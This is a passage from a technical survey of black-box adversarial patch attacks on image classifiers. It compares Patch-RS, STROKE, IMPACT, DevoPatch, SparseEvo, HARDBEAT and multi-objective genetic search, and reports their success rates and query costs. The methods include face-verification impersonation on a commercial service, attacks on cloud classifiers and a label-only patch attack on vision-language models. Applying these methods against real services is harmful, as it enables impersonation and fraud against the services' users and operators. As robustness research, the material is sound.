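| Patch | Width in pixels | Patch area | Random position | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plate" | 50 | 5.0% | 39% | 84% |
| "Plate" | 25 | 1.2% | 19% | 79% |
| "Plate" | 10 | 0.2% | not given | 69% |
| "Electric guitar" | 50 | 5.0% | 32% | 94% |
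| "Electric guitar" | 25 | 1.2% | 19% | 82% |
| "Electric guitar" | 10 | 0.2% | not given | 71% |

Position matters more than size here. Moving the 25-pixel plate from a random position to the best one raises its success rate by 60 percentage points, while shrinking the plate from 50 pixels to 10 at the best position lowers it by only 15. (The smallest patch covers 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, which is 0.2%, not the "barely 2%" that Kimhi and colleagues report.) The last column counts a photograph as fooled if any one of thousands of positions works. Trying every position would take up to 12,544 queries per photograph.

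The table also shows that position and content interact. The plate is the better 50-pixel patch at random positions, but the guitar is better at the best positions, so an attacker who chose the contents first, using random positions, would pick the wrong patch.

Kimhi and colleagues also tried to find good positions without querying the classifier. They used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel by object type, to place the patch where it covered as much of the object as possible. This raised the large plate's success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%, far below the 84% at the best position. They report an average gain of eight percentage points over random placement, but in their results for this patch on the four ordinary networks, the average gain is 6.5 points.

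Covering the object therefore only partly explains why a patch works. The journal version suggests that large objects have a few distinctive parts, such as a dog's head, and that covering the rest has little effect. It also suggests that a patch can work by adding a new object to the scene, so it may work as well beside the original object as on top of it. A 2022 result from Croce and colleagues fits this idea. They fooled ResNet-50 on 94.0% of images within 10,000 queries by changing only a two-pixel-wide frame around the edge of each photograph, which hides little of most objects.

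### Shape, with the position fixed

In 2022, Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Shape Matters*, kept each patch at a random position and let its outline change. Their outline is a polygon around a centre point, with corners at the ends of rays that spread out at equal angles. Lengthening a ray pushes the outline out in that direction. For each pixel, the program divides the pixel's distance from the centre by the outline's distance in the same direction. If q is this ratio, the mask is

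M = (1 − tanh(100 · (q − 1))) / 2.

The mask falls smoothly from almost exactly 1 at q = 0.95 to almost 0 at q = 1.05. This smooth edge lets a white-box attacker calculate how lengthening each ray would change the loss, which an ordinary mask doesn't allow because it jumps from 1 to 0 and has no useful gradient at the edge. A penalty applies when the patch exceeds its permitted area.

To isolate the effect of shape, Chen and colleagues first used plain white patches. These are the untargeted success rates with a limit of about 3% of the image:

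| Network, 2022 | Circle | Square | Free outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 23.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 6.8% | 4.4% | 25.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 20.7% |

The free outlines, which were jagged and deeply notched, did much better although they covered only about 2.5% of the image. When Chen and colleagues filled in the notches in attacks on ResNet-152, the area more than doubled, to 5.7%, but the success rate fell to 5.0%. The extra success must therefore come from the shape of the outline, perhaps because it adds misleading edges, and not from the area covered.

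Shape mattered less once gradients could also set the patch's contents. On ResNet-152, replacing a circle with a free outline raised the untargeted success rate from 44.8% to 52.2% at about 0.5% area, from 74.4% to 78.8% at 1%, and from 97.8% to 97.9% at 3%, where there was hardly any room for improvement. The free outlines also covered 13% to 20% less area than the circles, so the comparison somewhat understates their value. In targeted attacks, the gain was negligible at 1% area, where almost every attack failed, but at 5% the success rate rose from 72.8% to 78.1%.

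All of these attacks had access to gradients. Without gradients, each extra parameter describing the patch's outline makes the search longer, and a better shape may not improve the attack enough to justify the queries needed to find it.

### Patch-RS: one square, changed a little at a time

Patch-RS avoids the problem of shape by using one square patch of fixed size. It comes from *Sparse-RS*, whose final version appeared in 2022, and applies random search to the patch's position and contents:

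1. Fill the patch with 1,000 overlapping squares of random size and colour.
2. In four rounds out of five, repaint a random square inside the patch. Its red, green and blue values are each either 0 or 1, which gives eight possible colours.
3. In the fifth round, move the whole patch by a random distance.
4. Query the classifier after each change, and keep the change only if the loss falls.

Changes to the patch's content and position both get smaller as the search goes on. In a patch 20 pixels wide, the repainted squares start about 13 pixels wide and end as single pixels. A move can at first cover up to three quarters of the image's width, but this limit falls steadily to zero. Targeted attacks use larger patches and have more queries, so they move the patch only once every ten rounds.

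In 2022, Croce and colleagues compared Patch-RS, a black-box attack, with a white-box attack that also optimises the position. Patch-RS had 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones.

| Attack and network | Patch area | Patch-RS | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 79.5% | 82.2% |
| Untargeted, VGG | 0.8% | 87.8% | 98.3% |
| Targeted, ResNet-50 | 3.2% | 55.6% | 94.8% |
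| Targeted, VGG | 3.2% | 72.7% | 99.4% |

Patch-RS did nearly as well as the white-box attack in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 but much worse in targeted ones. A version of the white-box attack that estimated its gradients from queries did worse than Patch-RS in all four tests, succeeding on only 40.6% of images in the untargeted test on ResNet-50.

The search did not need a precise balance between position and contents. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the success rate stayed between 78.4% and 79.6% when the search spent half, a fifth or a tenth of its rounds on position. It fell to 72.0% when the search spent nine-tenths of them on position, probably because a 20 by 20 patch has 1,200 colour values to set but only two coordinates.

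Patch-RS never changes position and contents in the same round, so it can get stuck, as in the dog example. Its large early moves reduce this risk by letting it try distant positions before it has adapted the contents to one place.

Another version of *Sparse-RS* shows how much keeping the pixels together limits the attack. It chooses separate pixels anywhere in the image and, in each round, swaps some for others with random colours. In 2022 it fooled ResNet-50 on 94.6% of images by changing 50 pixels, an eighth as many as the 20 by 20 patch covers. It needed a mean of 1,176 queries, compared with 2,808 for the patch. In targeted attacks, changing 150 scattered pixels succeeded 95.6% of the time, although with a limit of 100,000 queries instead of 50,000. Scattered pixels wouldn't work as a sticker, but the result suggests that dividing a patch into several pieces should help.

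Croce and colleagues also removed the attacker's choice of position. They made 50 by 50 pixel patches meant to make a classifier assign any photograph to a chosen class, wherever the patch lies. The search tested each change on 30 photographs and ran for 100,000 rounds, so one patch took about three million queries. Averaged over ten classes, these patches succeeded 70.8% of the time on VGG and 30.4% on ResNet-50. Success varied greatly by class, and on ResNet-50 the patch for "digital clock" worked 92.5% of the time while the patch for "colobus", a monkey, never worked.

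### IMPACT: a population for the mask and contents

*IMPACT* (2025) searches over all four factors in two phases. In phase 1, differential evolution searches for the mask and the contents together, so one query can test a new mask with new contents, as the dog example requires. In phase 2, an evolution strategy refines the contents.

IMPACT keeps the search small by using a compact encoding instead of listing every pixel. A separate step merges small regions into connected patches with irregular outlines. These patches allow less freedom than scattered pixels, but someone could print them and cut them out.

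The order of the phases makes sense because fine details help little until the patch is in roughly the right place. If the search tuned every pixel first, it would have to redo much of that work whenever the mask moved.

### STROKE: add thin rectangles, then replace them

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) does not use a population. The attack draws strokes on the image, which are thin rotated rectangles, each in a single colour. For an untargeted attack at 2% area, every stroke is 24 pixels long and two pixels wide. The search sets only six numbers per stroke: two for the centre, one for the angle and three for the colour. Each stroke covers about 0.1% of the image, so covering 2% takes about 21 strokes.

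The search has two stages:

1. **Add.** Try 25 random strokes, one query each, and keep the one that leaves the true class with the lowest probability. Repeat until the strokes reach the area limit.
2. **Replace.** Remove one stroke, leave the others in place, and try 25 random replacements. Keep the best replacement if it beats the old stroke, and otherwise put the old one back. Then do the same with the next stroke, going round the list until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

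For targeted attacks, the strokes are only six pixels long, and the search raises the target's probability instead.

The replacement stage corrects a weakness of the textured attack, whose later agents can't move earlier patches. In a test on ResNet-50 with slightly shorter strokes, replacement raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at a nominal 1% area and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. But the version without replacement stopped once it had placed its strokes, probably after several hundred queries, while the full version could use 10,000. Some of the gain may come from the extra queries.

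Colour helped a little. Strokes of random colours fooled ResNet-50 on 98.4% of images with a mean of 796 queries, compared with 95.2% and 1,125 for white strokes. The single white patches in *Shape Matters*, which had a fixed position, reached only 23.6% on the related ResNet-152, even with gradients. So in untargeted attacks, the number and positions of the pieces seem to matter more than their content.

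Gupta and colleagues found that ellipses and circles worked about as well as rectangles, but their finer comparisons may be unreliable. On ResNet-50, squares six pixels wide needed a mean of 1,485 queries, while circles of the same area needed 742. Such similar shapes should not differ by a factor of two, so something other than shape may have changed between the runs.

### The attacks at the same nominal area

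Gupta and colleagues reran IMPACT and Patch-RS on the same 500 photographs and hardware as STROKE. The attacks on ResNet-50 were untargeted, with a nominal 2% area and at most 10,000 queries. Failed attacks were counted as 10,000 queries when calculating the mean number of queries.

| Attack, 2026 rerun | Success rate | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
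| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE uses fewer queries than IMPACT on average only because it fails less often. Failed attacks account for 420 of IMPACT's average of 839 queries but only 160 of STROKE's 796. Over successful attacks alone, IMPACT averaged about 437 queries and STROKE about 646. STROKE's successes may include some hard images on which IMPACT failed, but these figures give no evidence that STROKE needs fewer queries on the easier ones.

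IMPACT takes 100 times as much computing time as STROKE. Testing a model on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes three hours with STROKE and 13 days with IMPACT. The difference matters much less to someone attacking a commercial service. At Google Cloud's limit of 1,800 requests a minute, the queries alone would take about 27 seconds per image for STROKE and 28 for IMPACT, so IMPACT's extra computation would less than double the total time.

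The two area limits are also not equivalent, because Patch-RS has a fixed patch size, while STROKE limits the average area over a batch of images. The average includes images on which the attack has already succeeded, and these receive no more strokes. If the attack succeeds on eight images in a batch of ten with 0.5% of each covered, it can cover 8% of each of the other two before the average reaches 2%. Ignoring overlaps, any image on which the attack has not succeeded when STROKE starts replacing strokes must have more than the average area covered, because the finished images have less.

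The 2% limit on average area may never have applied on VGG-16. STROKE fooled the classifier on every image with a mean of 176 queries, or about seven strokes, which cover roughly 0.7% of the image. If the average never reached 2%, the search kept adding strokes on hard images, and only a separate cap on the number of strokes could have limited the area.

STROKE's lead of 2.6 percentage points in the rerun amounts to about 13 of the 500 photographs. These are probably hard photographs, which are the ones that can receive extra area. Limiting the area for each image could therefore remove the lead.

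The next table adds two more networks and targeted attacks, again with a nominal 2% area and 10,000 queries. Gupta and colleagues produced only the STROKE figures and copied the others from the IMPACT paper. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries.

| Attack | Goal | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | Untargeted | 98.4%; 796 | 100%; 176 | 95.2%; 1,131 |
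| IMPACT | Untargeted | 96.4%; 1,044 | 95.2%; 1,069 | 95.0%; 1,157 |
| Patch-RS | Untargeted | 93.6%; 1,408 | 94.4%; 1,191 | 91.8%; 1,524 |
| Texture dictionary | Untargeted | 57.0%; 5,091 | 59.8%; 4,777 | 55.2%; 5,237 |
| STROKE | Targeted | 43.0%; 7,544 | 80.0%; 4,417 | 70.8%; 5,684 |
| IMPACT | Targeted | 57.8%; 7,148 | 35.4%; 8,295 | 48.2%; 7,552 |
| Patch-RS | Targeted | 20.0%; 8,885 | 30.8%; 8,425 | 17.8%; 9,057 |
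| Texture dictionary | Targeted | 15.4%; 9,479 | 16.8%; 9,321 | 13.6%; 9,553 |

The copied success rates seem fairly reliable for untargeted attacks, since the rerun on ResNet-50 came within 1.2 percentage points of them. The copied query counts seem less reliable. When Gupta and colleagues reran Patch-RS on ViT-B/16, it needed a mean of 2,915 queries, nearly twice the copied figure.

They report no reruns of the other targeted attacks, where the differences are largest. IMPACT leads by about 15 points on ResNet-50, while STROKE leads by 45 on VGG-16 and 23 on ViT-B/16. STROKE's loose area limit probably helps it less here, because fewer images are fooled early and hold the average down. However, IMPACT's small gain on VGG-16 looks odd. Doubling the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised its targeted success from 34.6% to only 35.4% on VGG-16, compared with a rise from 38.4% to 57.8% on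 ResNet-50. Without a rerun, it is hard to know how much of STROKE's lead on VGG-16 is real.

### Why the dictionary attack falls behind

The textured attack fooled ResNet-50 almost every time in 2020, but in the copied results, with 10,000 queries, it succeeds on only 51.0% of images at 1% area and 57.0% at 2%. The main reason is that it relied on adding more patches. With squares of 2%, the 2020 attack used an average of about 1.55 per photograph, so at least 45% of the photographs must have needed only one square. The rest needed two or more, which a total area of 2% doesn't allow. A success rate of 57% is therefore consistent with the original results.

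Success drops more for targeted attacks because they needed about four such squares and, on average, more than 10,000 queries. With only one square and fewer queries, their success rate falls from 97.6% to 15.4%.

Smaller patches also show less of each texture. A square covering 1% of the image is about 22 pixels wide, half the width of the 4% squares used in 2020. An attacker using textures could choose a better crop but could not change its pixels. Patch-RS starts with meaningless coloured squares, but it can keep adjusting them to the photograph until it runs out of queries.

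The agent also learns slowly. In their single-patch tests, Croce and colleagues used settings that the textured attack's designers had recommended, with 400 queries for each update of the agent. A limit of 10,000 queries therefore allows only 25 updates, whereas Patch-RS can accept an improvement after any query.

### When a population is worth its cost

The evidence gives little reason to use a population of candidates for untargeted patches. STROKE improves a single set of strokes and matches IMPACT's success rate with about as many queries and a hundredth of the computing time. Even Patch-RS, which uses one square covering 2% of the image, causes more than 90% of images to be misclassified. Many combinations of position and content seem to work, so a search seldom needs to change both at once.

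A population has more scope to help in targeted attacks. STROKE keeps whichever stroke helps most at the moment, so it may miss strokes that raise the target's probability only in combination. This could explain IMPACT's lead on ResNet-50. In a smaller test on the CIFAR datasets, also with ResNet-50, IMPACT led only on the dataset with more classes. At a nominal 5% area and with at most 5,000 queries, IMPACT succeeded in 90.1% of targeted attacks on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.8% for STROKE, and both needed about 1,550 queries. On CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes, STROKE succeeded every time with a mean of 186 queries, while IMPACT succeeded 92.7% of the time with a mean of 1,634.

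The explanation doesn't account for STROKE's better results on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 with the same 1,000 classes. The attacks also differ in much more than the population. IMPACT evolves irregular regions and then refines their contents, while STROKE draws plain rectangles under a looser area limit. To measure what the population contributes, researchers would have to run both kinds of search on the same strokes, with the same area limit for every image.

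Until someone does, it makes sense to start with the search that needs fewer queries and less computing time. If it fails on a targeted attack, a population-based search is worth trying, provided that the attacker has enough computing time and can make the extra queries.

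## Evolving patches when only the label is returned

Patch-RS, STROKE and the textured attack all depend on probabilities, which a label-only attacker can't see. A change that cuts the margin between "dog" and "wolf" from 0.50 to 0.20 is progress, but the classifier returns "dog" before and after.

Almost every small change to a photograph leaves the label the same, so a fitness function based on labels gives nearly every candidate the same value. Selection then picks parents at random until a candidate gets a different label. This can happen by luck in an untargeted attack, but in a targeted attack on ImageNet, a candidate almost never gets the target label by chance.

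In 2023, Chen and colleagues measured how much less often score-based patch attacks succeed when the classifier returns only a label. They turned each label into invented probabilities, with about 0.90 for the returned class and the rest shared equally among the others, so the attacks could run unchanged. In targeted attacks on ResNet-152, Patch-RS succeeded on one image in 1,000, even with 50,000 queries and a patch covering 24% of the image. In untargeted attacks with a patch covering 10% of the image, it succeeded on 55.4% of images.

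### Starting from a success

The usual remedy is to run the search backwards. The attacker starts with an image that already gets the wanted label, such as a photograph of the target class, and gradually makes it more like the original. The search minimises this cost:

cost = size of the change, if the label is the wanted one; infinity, if it is not.

The attacker can calculate the size of the change without the classifier, and can use it to compare candidates even when they all get the same label. The attacker queries the classifier only to confirm that the label still holds.

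This changes what the success rate means, because the attack has succeeded before the search begins. When an image is hard to attack, the search ends with a large change remaining instead of a failure.

### DevoPatch: two corners and a borrowed picture

DevoPatch describes a rectangular patch by the coordinates of two opposite corners, which are four whole numbers. It copies the patch's contents from a photograph of the target class, so it doesn't need to search for colours. A 224 by 224 image has about 620 million possible rectangles. The search minimises the patch's area.

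Because the copying rule takes each pixel in the patch from the same row and column of the target photograph, a leopard in the middle of its own photograph can appear only in the middle of the dog photograph. Moving the patch also changes which part of the leopard it shows.

The search starts by drawing ten rectangles whose corners lie within 78 pixels of the image's edges. These cover about 42% of the image on average before the search checks any labels. If a rectangle doesn't produce the target label, the search draws another, and after repeated failures it uses almost the whole target photograph.

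Each later step makes one child from the best member and two others picked at random:

child = best + (j − q) + noise,

where the noise changes each number by −1, 0 or +1. The table works through one step.

| Candidate | Top | Left | Bottom | Right | Area in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 60 | 50 | 170 | 160 | 12,100 |
| j | 64 | 48 | 180 | 170 | 14,152 |
| q | 58 | 52 | 182 | 172 | 14,880 |
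| Best + (j − q) | 66 | 46 | 168 | 158 | 11,424 |
| Child, after noise of (+1, 0, −1, 0) | 67 | 46 | 167 | 158 | 11,200 |

The search now queries the classifier with the child. If the label is still "leopard", the child replaces the worst member and becomes the new best, and the smallest patch area falls from 24.1% to 22.3%. If the label is anything else, the search assigns the child an infinite cost and discards it.

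DevoPatch multiplies the difference by 1 instead of a fraction such as 0.5 because its members end up about one pixel apart, and half a pixel could round to zero.

The printed algorithm wastes some queries by querying every child. The attacker knows a child's area before querying, and a child larger than the worst member of the population can't join it, whatever its label.

### Results on ResNet-152

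Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images, with limits of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. Each cell gives the success rate, the average patch area and the mean number of queries.

| Attack, labels only, 2023 | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangles placed by an agent | 99.5%; 14.1%; 10,000 | 1.8%; 35.9%; 50,000 |
| Patch-RS | 55.4%; 10.05%; 4,754 | 0.1%; 24.1%; 49,950 |
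| Texture dictionary | 84.8%; 10.05%; 2,768 | 82.0%; 24.1%; 12,614 |
| DevoPatch | 100%; 10.0%; 1,350 | 100%; 23.8%; 1,262 |

The dictionary attack works far better here than Patch-RS because a large enough piece of the right texture can change the label outright. DevoPatch had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries, and the results were similar on a vision transformer and on MLP-Mixer, a network with neither convolutions nor attention. Attacks on those two networks required slightly larger patches, covering 14% to 15% of the image for untargeted attacks and about 26% for targeted ones.

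The success rates are less comparable than they look, because Chen and colleagues fixed the patch area for the dictionary attack and Patch-RS, while DevoPatch has no area limit. The fixed areas match single squares 71 and 110 pixels wide. DevoPatch's 23.8% is an average, so on some images its patch must be larger than the square that the dictionary attack had to use. If DevoPatch were limited to 24.1% on every image, its targeted success rate would be lower than 100%, and could even be lower than the dictionary attack's 82.0%.

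The query counts are also hard to compare directly. The averages for the other attacks appear to count each failure as the full query limit. With failures excluded, the dictionary attack would average about 1,470 queries in untargeted attacks, close to DevoPatch's 1,350, and about 4,400 in targeted ones. Chen and colleagues count DevoPatch's queries only up to the last improvement, but an attacker can't tell that an improvement is the last without sending more queries.

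DevoPatch stops improving early because its population is small. Once the ten rectangles are nearly identical, only the one-pixel noise is left to change them. Tests with a narrower range of starting rectangles showed that larger populations stay varied for longer.

| Population | Untargeted: area; queries | Targeted: area; queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.5%; 769 | 29.5%; 739 |
| 10 | 12.2%; 1,327 | 25.5%; 1,317 |
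| 20 | 9.4%; 2,620 | 22.8%; 2,678 |
| 30 | 8.1%; 4,164 | 22.3%; 4,125 |

The success rate was 100% throughout. In untargeted attacks, a population of 30 halved the patch area compared with a population of five. In targeted attacks, the area nearly stopped shrinking at about 22%, and multiplying the differences by 4 instead of 1 only reduced it to 21.2%, using 6,909 queries. The encoding may limit further reduction, since the search can't move the leopard to a better place or choose a different leopard.

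The choice of target photograph matters little on average. Over five random draws, the mean targeted area was 22.8%, with a spread of 0.6 percentage points. Photographs from the internet worked about as well as ones from ImageNet.

### An error or a mixed picture?

A patch covering 23.8% of the image has the same area as a square 109 pixels wide, and it shows part of a real object. If a quarter of a dog photograph shows a leopard's head, perhaps over the dog's own head, "leopard" may be a fair answer from a classifier that can give only one label.

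Some of the evidence supports this reading. Chen and colleagues found that Grad-CAM heat maps for the predicted class centred on the patch, so the classifier was apparently recognising the pasted object. When they replaced the target photograph with a plain colour, targeted success fell to around 0.1%, so the targeted attack depends on the object's appearance.

Plain colours still worked in every untargeted attack but one, with patches of 13.5% to 15.3% instead of 10.0%. A blue rectangle does not add a second object to the image, so most of the untargeted effect seems to come from hiding the right part of the original. If that part is most of the dog, a wrong label may be reasonable.

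The transfer results suggest the opposite. If the patched images plainly showed a leopard, other networks should often classify them as leopards too. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that also worked on a second network. Chen and colleagues made the white-box patches by keeping the position and shape of DevoPatch's patches and using gradients to generate the contents.

| Made on | Tested on | DevoPatch | White-box patch |
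|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | 10.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | MLP-Mixer | 14.6% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-152 | 18.2% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | MLP-Mixer | 18.2% | 0% |
| MLP-Mixer | ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 0% |
| MLP-Mixer | ViT-B/16 | 15.5% | 0% |

Transfer may be weak partly because the search shrinks each patch until the first network only just gives the picture the intended label, so another network could easily give it a different one. But agreement in only 10% to 20% of cases suggests that the search also finds places where one particular network gives the patch unusual weight. Using a real object still helps transfer, since the white-box patches hardly transferred at all.

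Showing people the patched images and asking for one label would directly test whether the classifier's answers are defensible. Chen and colleagues didn't do this, so their targeted success rate probably includes defensible answers as well as real errors.

Face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, gives a clearer case. Chen and colleagues pasted part of one person's face over another's, and the network ArcFace accepted the result as the first person with an average patch area of 12.3% and 960 queries. This is an error because the patched face still belongs to the second person.

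### Shrinking a change to the whole face

The mixed-picture objection is weak against attacks that shrink the change until it is hard to see. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, used the same kind of objective function, with L2 distance in place of patch area. For impersonation, their search starts from a photograph of the person being impersonated and moves toward the attacker's photograph.

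Random noise alone would almost never bring the image closer. Let d be the distance to the original, n the number of values in the image and σ the spread of the noise. Adding noise z changes the squared distance by

|z|² − 2z · (original − current).

The first term is about σ²n. The second is typically about 2σd, because random noise in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction. The distance falls only if a standard Gaussian draw exceeds σn/(2d). The paper uses 37,632 values and sets σ to 0.01d, so the draw would have to exceed 188, which never happens in practice.

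Dong and colleagues therefore add a pull toward the original:

new image = current + z + μ · (original − current).

The image loses the wanted label if μ is too large, and progress is slow if μ is too small. The one-fifth rule multiplies μ by exp(P − 0.2), where P is the recent share of successful steps, so μ grows by 22% at P = 0.4 and shrinks by 18% at P = 0.

The rest is a (1+1) version of CMA-ES with a separate variance for each value. It searches a coarse grid of 6,075 values and changes about 300 of them per step, favouring those that changed a lot in earlier successful steps. The search thus builds a record of useful directions from yes-or-no answers.

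In the 2019 impersonation tests on ArcFace, the typical change made by the evolutionary attack after 10,000 queries was 1.6 of the 255 brightness steps. For the older boundary attack, a random walk along the edge of the region with the wanted label, it was 8.8. After 100,000 queries the two were almost equal, at 0.9 and 1.1, so the evolutionary search mainly saves queries. The poster for *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* also reports attacks on a commercial service, the face verification interface of Tencent's AI Open Platform.

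### SparseEvo: a map of pixels

SparseEvo, a label-only attack from 2022, reduces the number of changed pixels instead. Like DevoPatch, it takes its colours from a starting image, but each candidate is a map with a 1 for every pixel taken from that image and a 0 for every original pixel. The taken pixels can lie anywhere, so they form scattered dots rather than a patch.

To make a child, the search mixes two random members bit by bit. The child gets a 1 only where both this mixture and the best member have a 1. If the best member is 110111 and the mixture is 101110, the child is 100110. Mutation then turns a few of the child's 1s into 0s.

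A child can never contain a borrowed pixel that the best member lacks. If it drops any pixels and keeps the wanted label, it becomes the new best member, and those pixels never return. The population therefore only provides candidates for which pixels to remove next. This may explain why populations of 10 to 50 gave nearly the same results in the original tests.

In 2022, SparseEvo's untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 changed a median of 0.08% of the pixels, or about 40, after 2,000 queries. Targeted attacks needed many more queries. They changed a median of 5.1% of the pixels after 10,000 queries and 0.76% after 20,000.

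*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced the evolutionary search with a learned schedule. The attack restores groups of colour values to the original and keeps each restoration if the label stays the same. An agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses the size of the groups and which to try first. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries, the median change was 0.34%, compared with 0.70% for the paper's rerun of SparseEvo.

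Part of this lead may come from how the two attacks count changes. RLGPA can restore a pixel's red value and leave its green and blue values changed, while SparseEvo switches whole pixels. RLGPA's change to 0.34% of the colour values could therefore touch up to 1.02% of the pixels, more than SparseEvo's 0.70%.

RLGPA also starts slowly. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it had brought only 24% of targeted attacks below a 5% change, compared with 90% for SparseEvo. After 2,000 queries, it was ahead, 99% to 95%.

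The agent depends heavily on its training. On CIFAR-10, the full method brought 59% of targeted attacks below a 1% change within 2,000 queries. The figure fell to 21% when Zhou and colleagues switched off the training, and to 46% when they replaced the agent's choices with random ones. But a fixed rule that uses neither a population nor a trained agent reached 57%, too close to 59% to show that the trained agent is better. For each value, the rule records how often restoring its group kept the label, and it tries the groups with the best records first.

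### One patch for many images

An attacker can also get a graded signal from labels by testing one patch on many images. If one patch makes the classifier label 12 of 100 cat photographs "dog" and another makes it mislabel 15 that way, the second patch is better. *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023) uses this signal to make patches that work on unseen images of one class. Testing a patch on all 100 images takes 100 queries, so a limit of 50,000 queries allows at most 500 such tests. Those 50,000 queries would cost about $75 at Google Cloud's 2025 price, but the attacker pays once and can reuse the patch.

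Tao and colleagues considered a genetic algorithm because it keeps good patches from earlier in the search. A random walk keeps only its current position and may take a long time to find a good region. They objected that each generation of a genetic algorithm needs many queries and most of the offspring are poor.

Their own attack, HARDBEAT, still remembers good patches but doesn't produce large numbers of offspring. It estimates a direction of improvement by adding small random changes to the patch and checking the labels. Sometimes it returns to one of the four best patches so far, or blends one of them with a similar patch that also worked well. This blending is a form of crossover, though HARDBEAT uses it only to choose where to search next.

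The experiments tested 7 by 7 pixel patches, covering 4.8% of the image, on all 90 pairs of original and target class. The table gives the number of pairs for which the patch fooled the classifier on more than half of the test images.

| Attack, 2023 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | SVHN (house numbers), ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| HARDBEAT | 25 | 34 |
| HopSkipJump, which also estimates directions from labels | 7 | 9 |
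| Genetic algorithm | 4 | 7 |
| Random walk (Markov chain Monte Carlo) | 4 | 6 |
| SparseEvo, adapted | 0 | 0 |

The genetic algorithm did no better than the random walk on CIFAR-10. But Tao and colleagues don't give its population size or operators, so better tuning might have improved its results. SparseEvo had a harder task than the one it was built for, because pixels that make the classifier see a dog in one photograph may not work on a hundred others.

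Removing any of three parts of HARDBEAT made it less effective on CIFAR-10. The count fell from 25 pairs to 20 without the return to earlier patches, and to 14 without blending. It fell furthest, to nine, when the attack no longer improved its estimate of direction by giving extra weight to images on which the patch was improving.

Tao and colleagues also trained digit classifiers on two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, and attacked them with ten images and 240 queries per patch. HARDBEAT fooled an average of 74% of test images on each service. The ten class pairs they used on each were probably easy, because in the local tests on the same dataset only 14 of 90 pairs exceeded 70%, even with 50,000 queries.

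Label-only patch attacks have since targeted models that answer in text. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) reports an 81% success rate with 150 queries for its patch, and 69% with 300 queries for noise over the whole image. A text answer can carry more information than a class label. In its targeted tests, the paper measures how close the model's answer is in meaning to the attacker's chosen text, which gives a graded score that a bare label doesn't provide.

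## Patches made to look natural or to be printed

Most of the patches described so far are easy to notice because they consist of saturated squares, scattered strokes or pieces of another photograph. An attacker can make a patch hard to notice by matching it to the part of the image it covers. The attacker can also make it look like an ordinary picture, such as a print on a shirt, so that people see it but don't suspect anything. Both approaches restrict what the patch may contain, which usually leaves fewer candidates that fool the classifier.

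### Ranking candidates on two goals

Suppose a search has found four patches. A negative margin means a wrong label, and a visibility of 0 means that the patch is identical to what it covers. The simplest way to rank them is to combine both goals in a single number:

fitness = −margin − w · visibility.

| Candidate | Margin | Visibility | Fitness at w = 0.6 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
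| A | −0.30 | 0.60 | −0.06 | −0.30 | −0.90 |
| B | −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.28 | −0.40 | −0.70 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

A ranks first if the weight w is below about 0.71, B if w is between 0.71 and 1.25, and D if w is higher, although D doesn't fool the classifier at all. The attacker has to choose w before knowing what trade-offs are possible, and may have to repeat the whole search after a bad choice.

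Some good candidates don't get the best score at any weight. If B had a visibility of 0.40, it would still be the least visible patch that works, but at every w, either A or D would score better.

Multi-objective search keeps the goals separate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. B dominates C because its margin and visibility are both lower. No candidate dominates A, B or D, so these three form the Pareto front. Any candidate that is better than one of them on one goal is worse on another. The attacker can choose from the front after the search, and here would choose B.

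NSGA-II, the most widely used genetic algorithm of this kind, selects survivors as follows:

1. Pool the parents and their children.
2. Put every candidate that nothing dominates in the first front. Set these aside, put every remaining candidate that nothing else dominates in the second front, and continue until all have a place.
3. Fill the next generation front by front.
4. If a front has too many members for the places left, keep those with the most space around them.

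The algorithm measures the space around a candidate, called the crowding distance, by taking the gap between the candidate's two neighbours on each goal, dividing it by the front's full range on that goal, and adding up the results. It gives candidates at the ends of the front an infinite crowding distance.

With three places to fill, A, B and D would survive. With two, NSGA-II would keep A and D because they are at the ends, and lose B, the patch the attacker wants. Real populations are large enough to make this unlikely, but the algorithm still uses many queries on patches that are too weak to work or too visible to use.

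Williams (2023), in *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation*, had already applied multi-objective search to image classifiers, though with scattered pixels instead of patches. *Evolutionary Black-box Patch Attacks on Face Verification* (2025) compares four genetic algorithms that evolve a patch of 20 by 20 pixels on a face. They have the same two goals, to mislead the system and to blend in, but rank candidates differently:

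- One adds both goals into a single fitness, which fixes the trade-off in advance.
- One favours patches that blend in, at the expense of attack strength.
- One favours attack strength, so it has less reason to hide the patch.
- NSGA-II keeps both goals separate and gives up speed, since it has to maintain a whole front.

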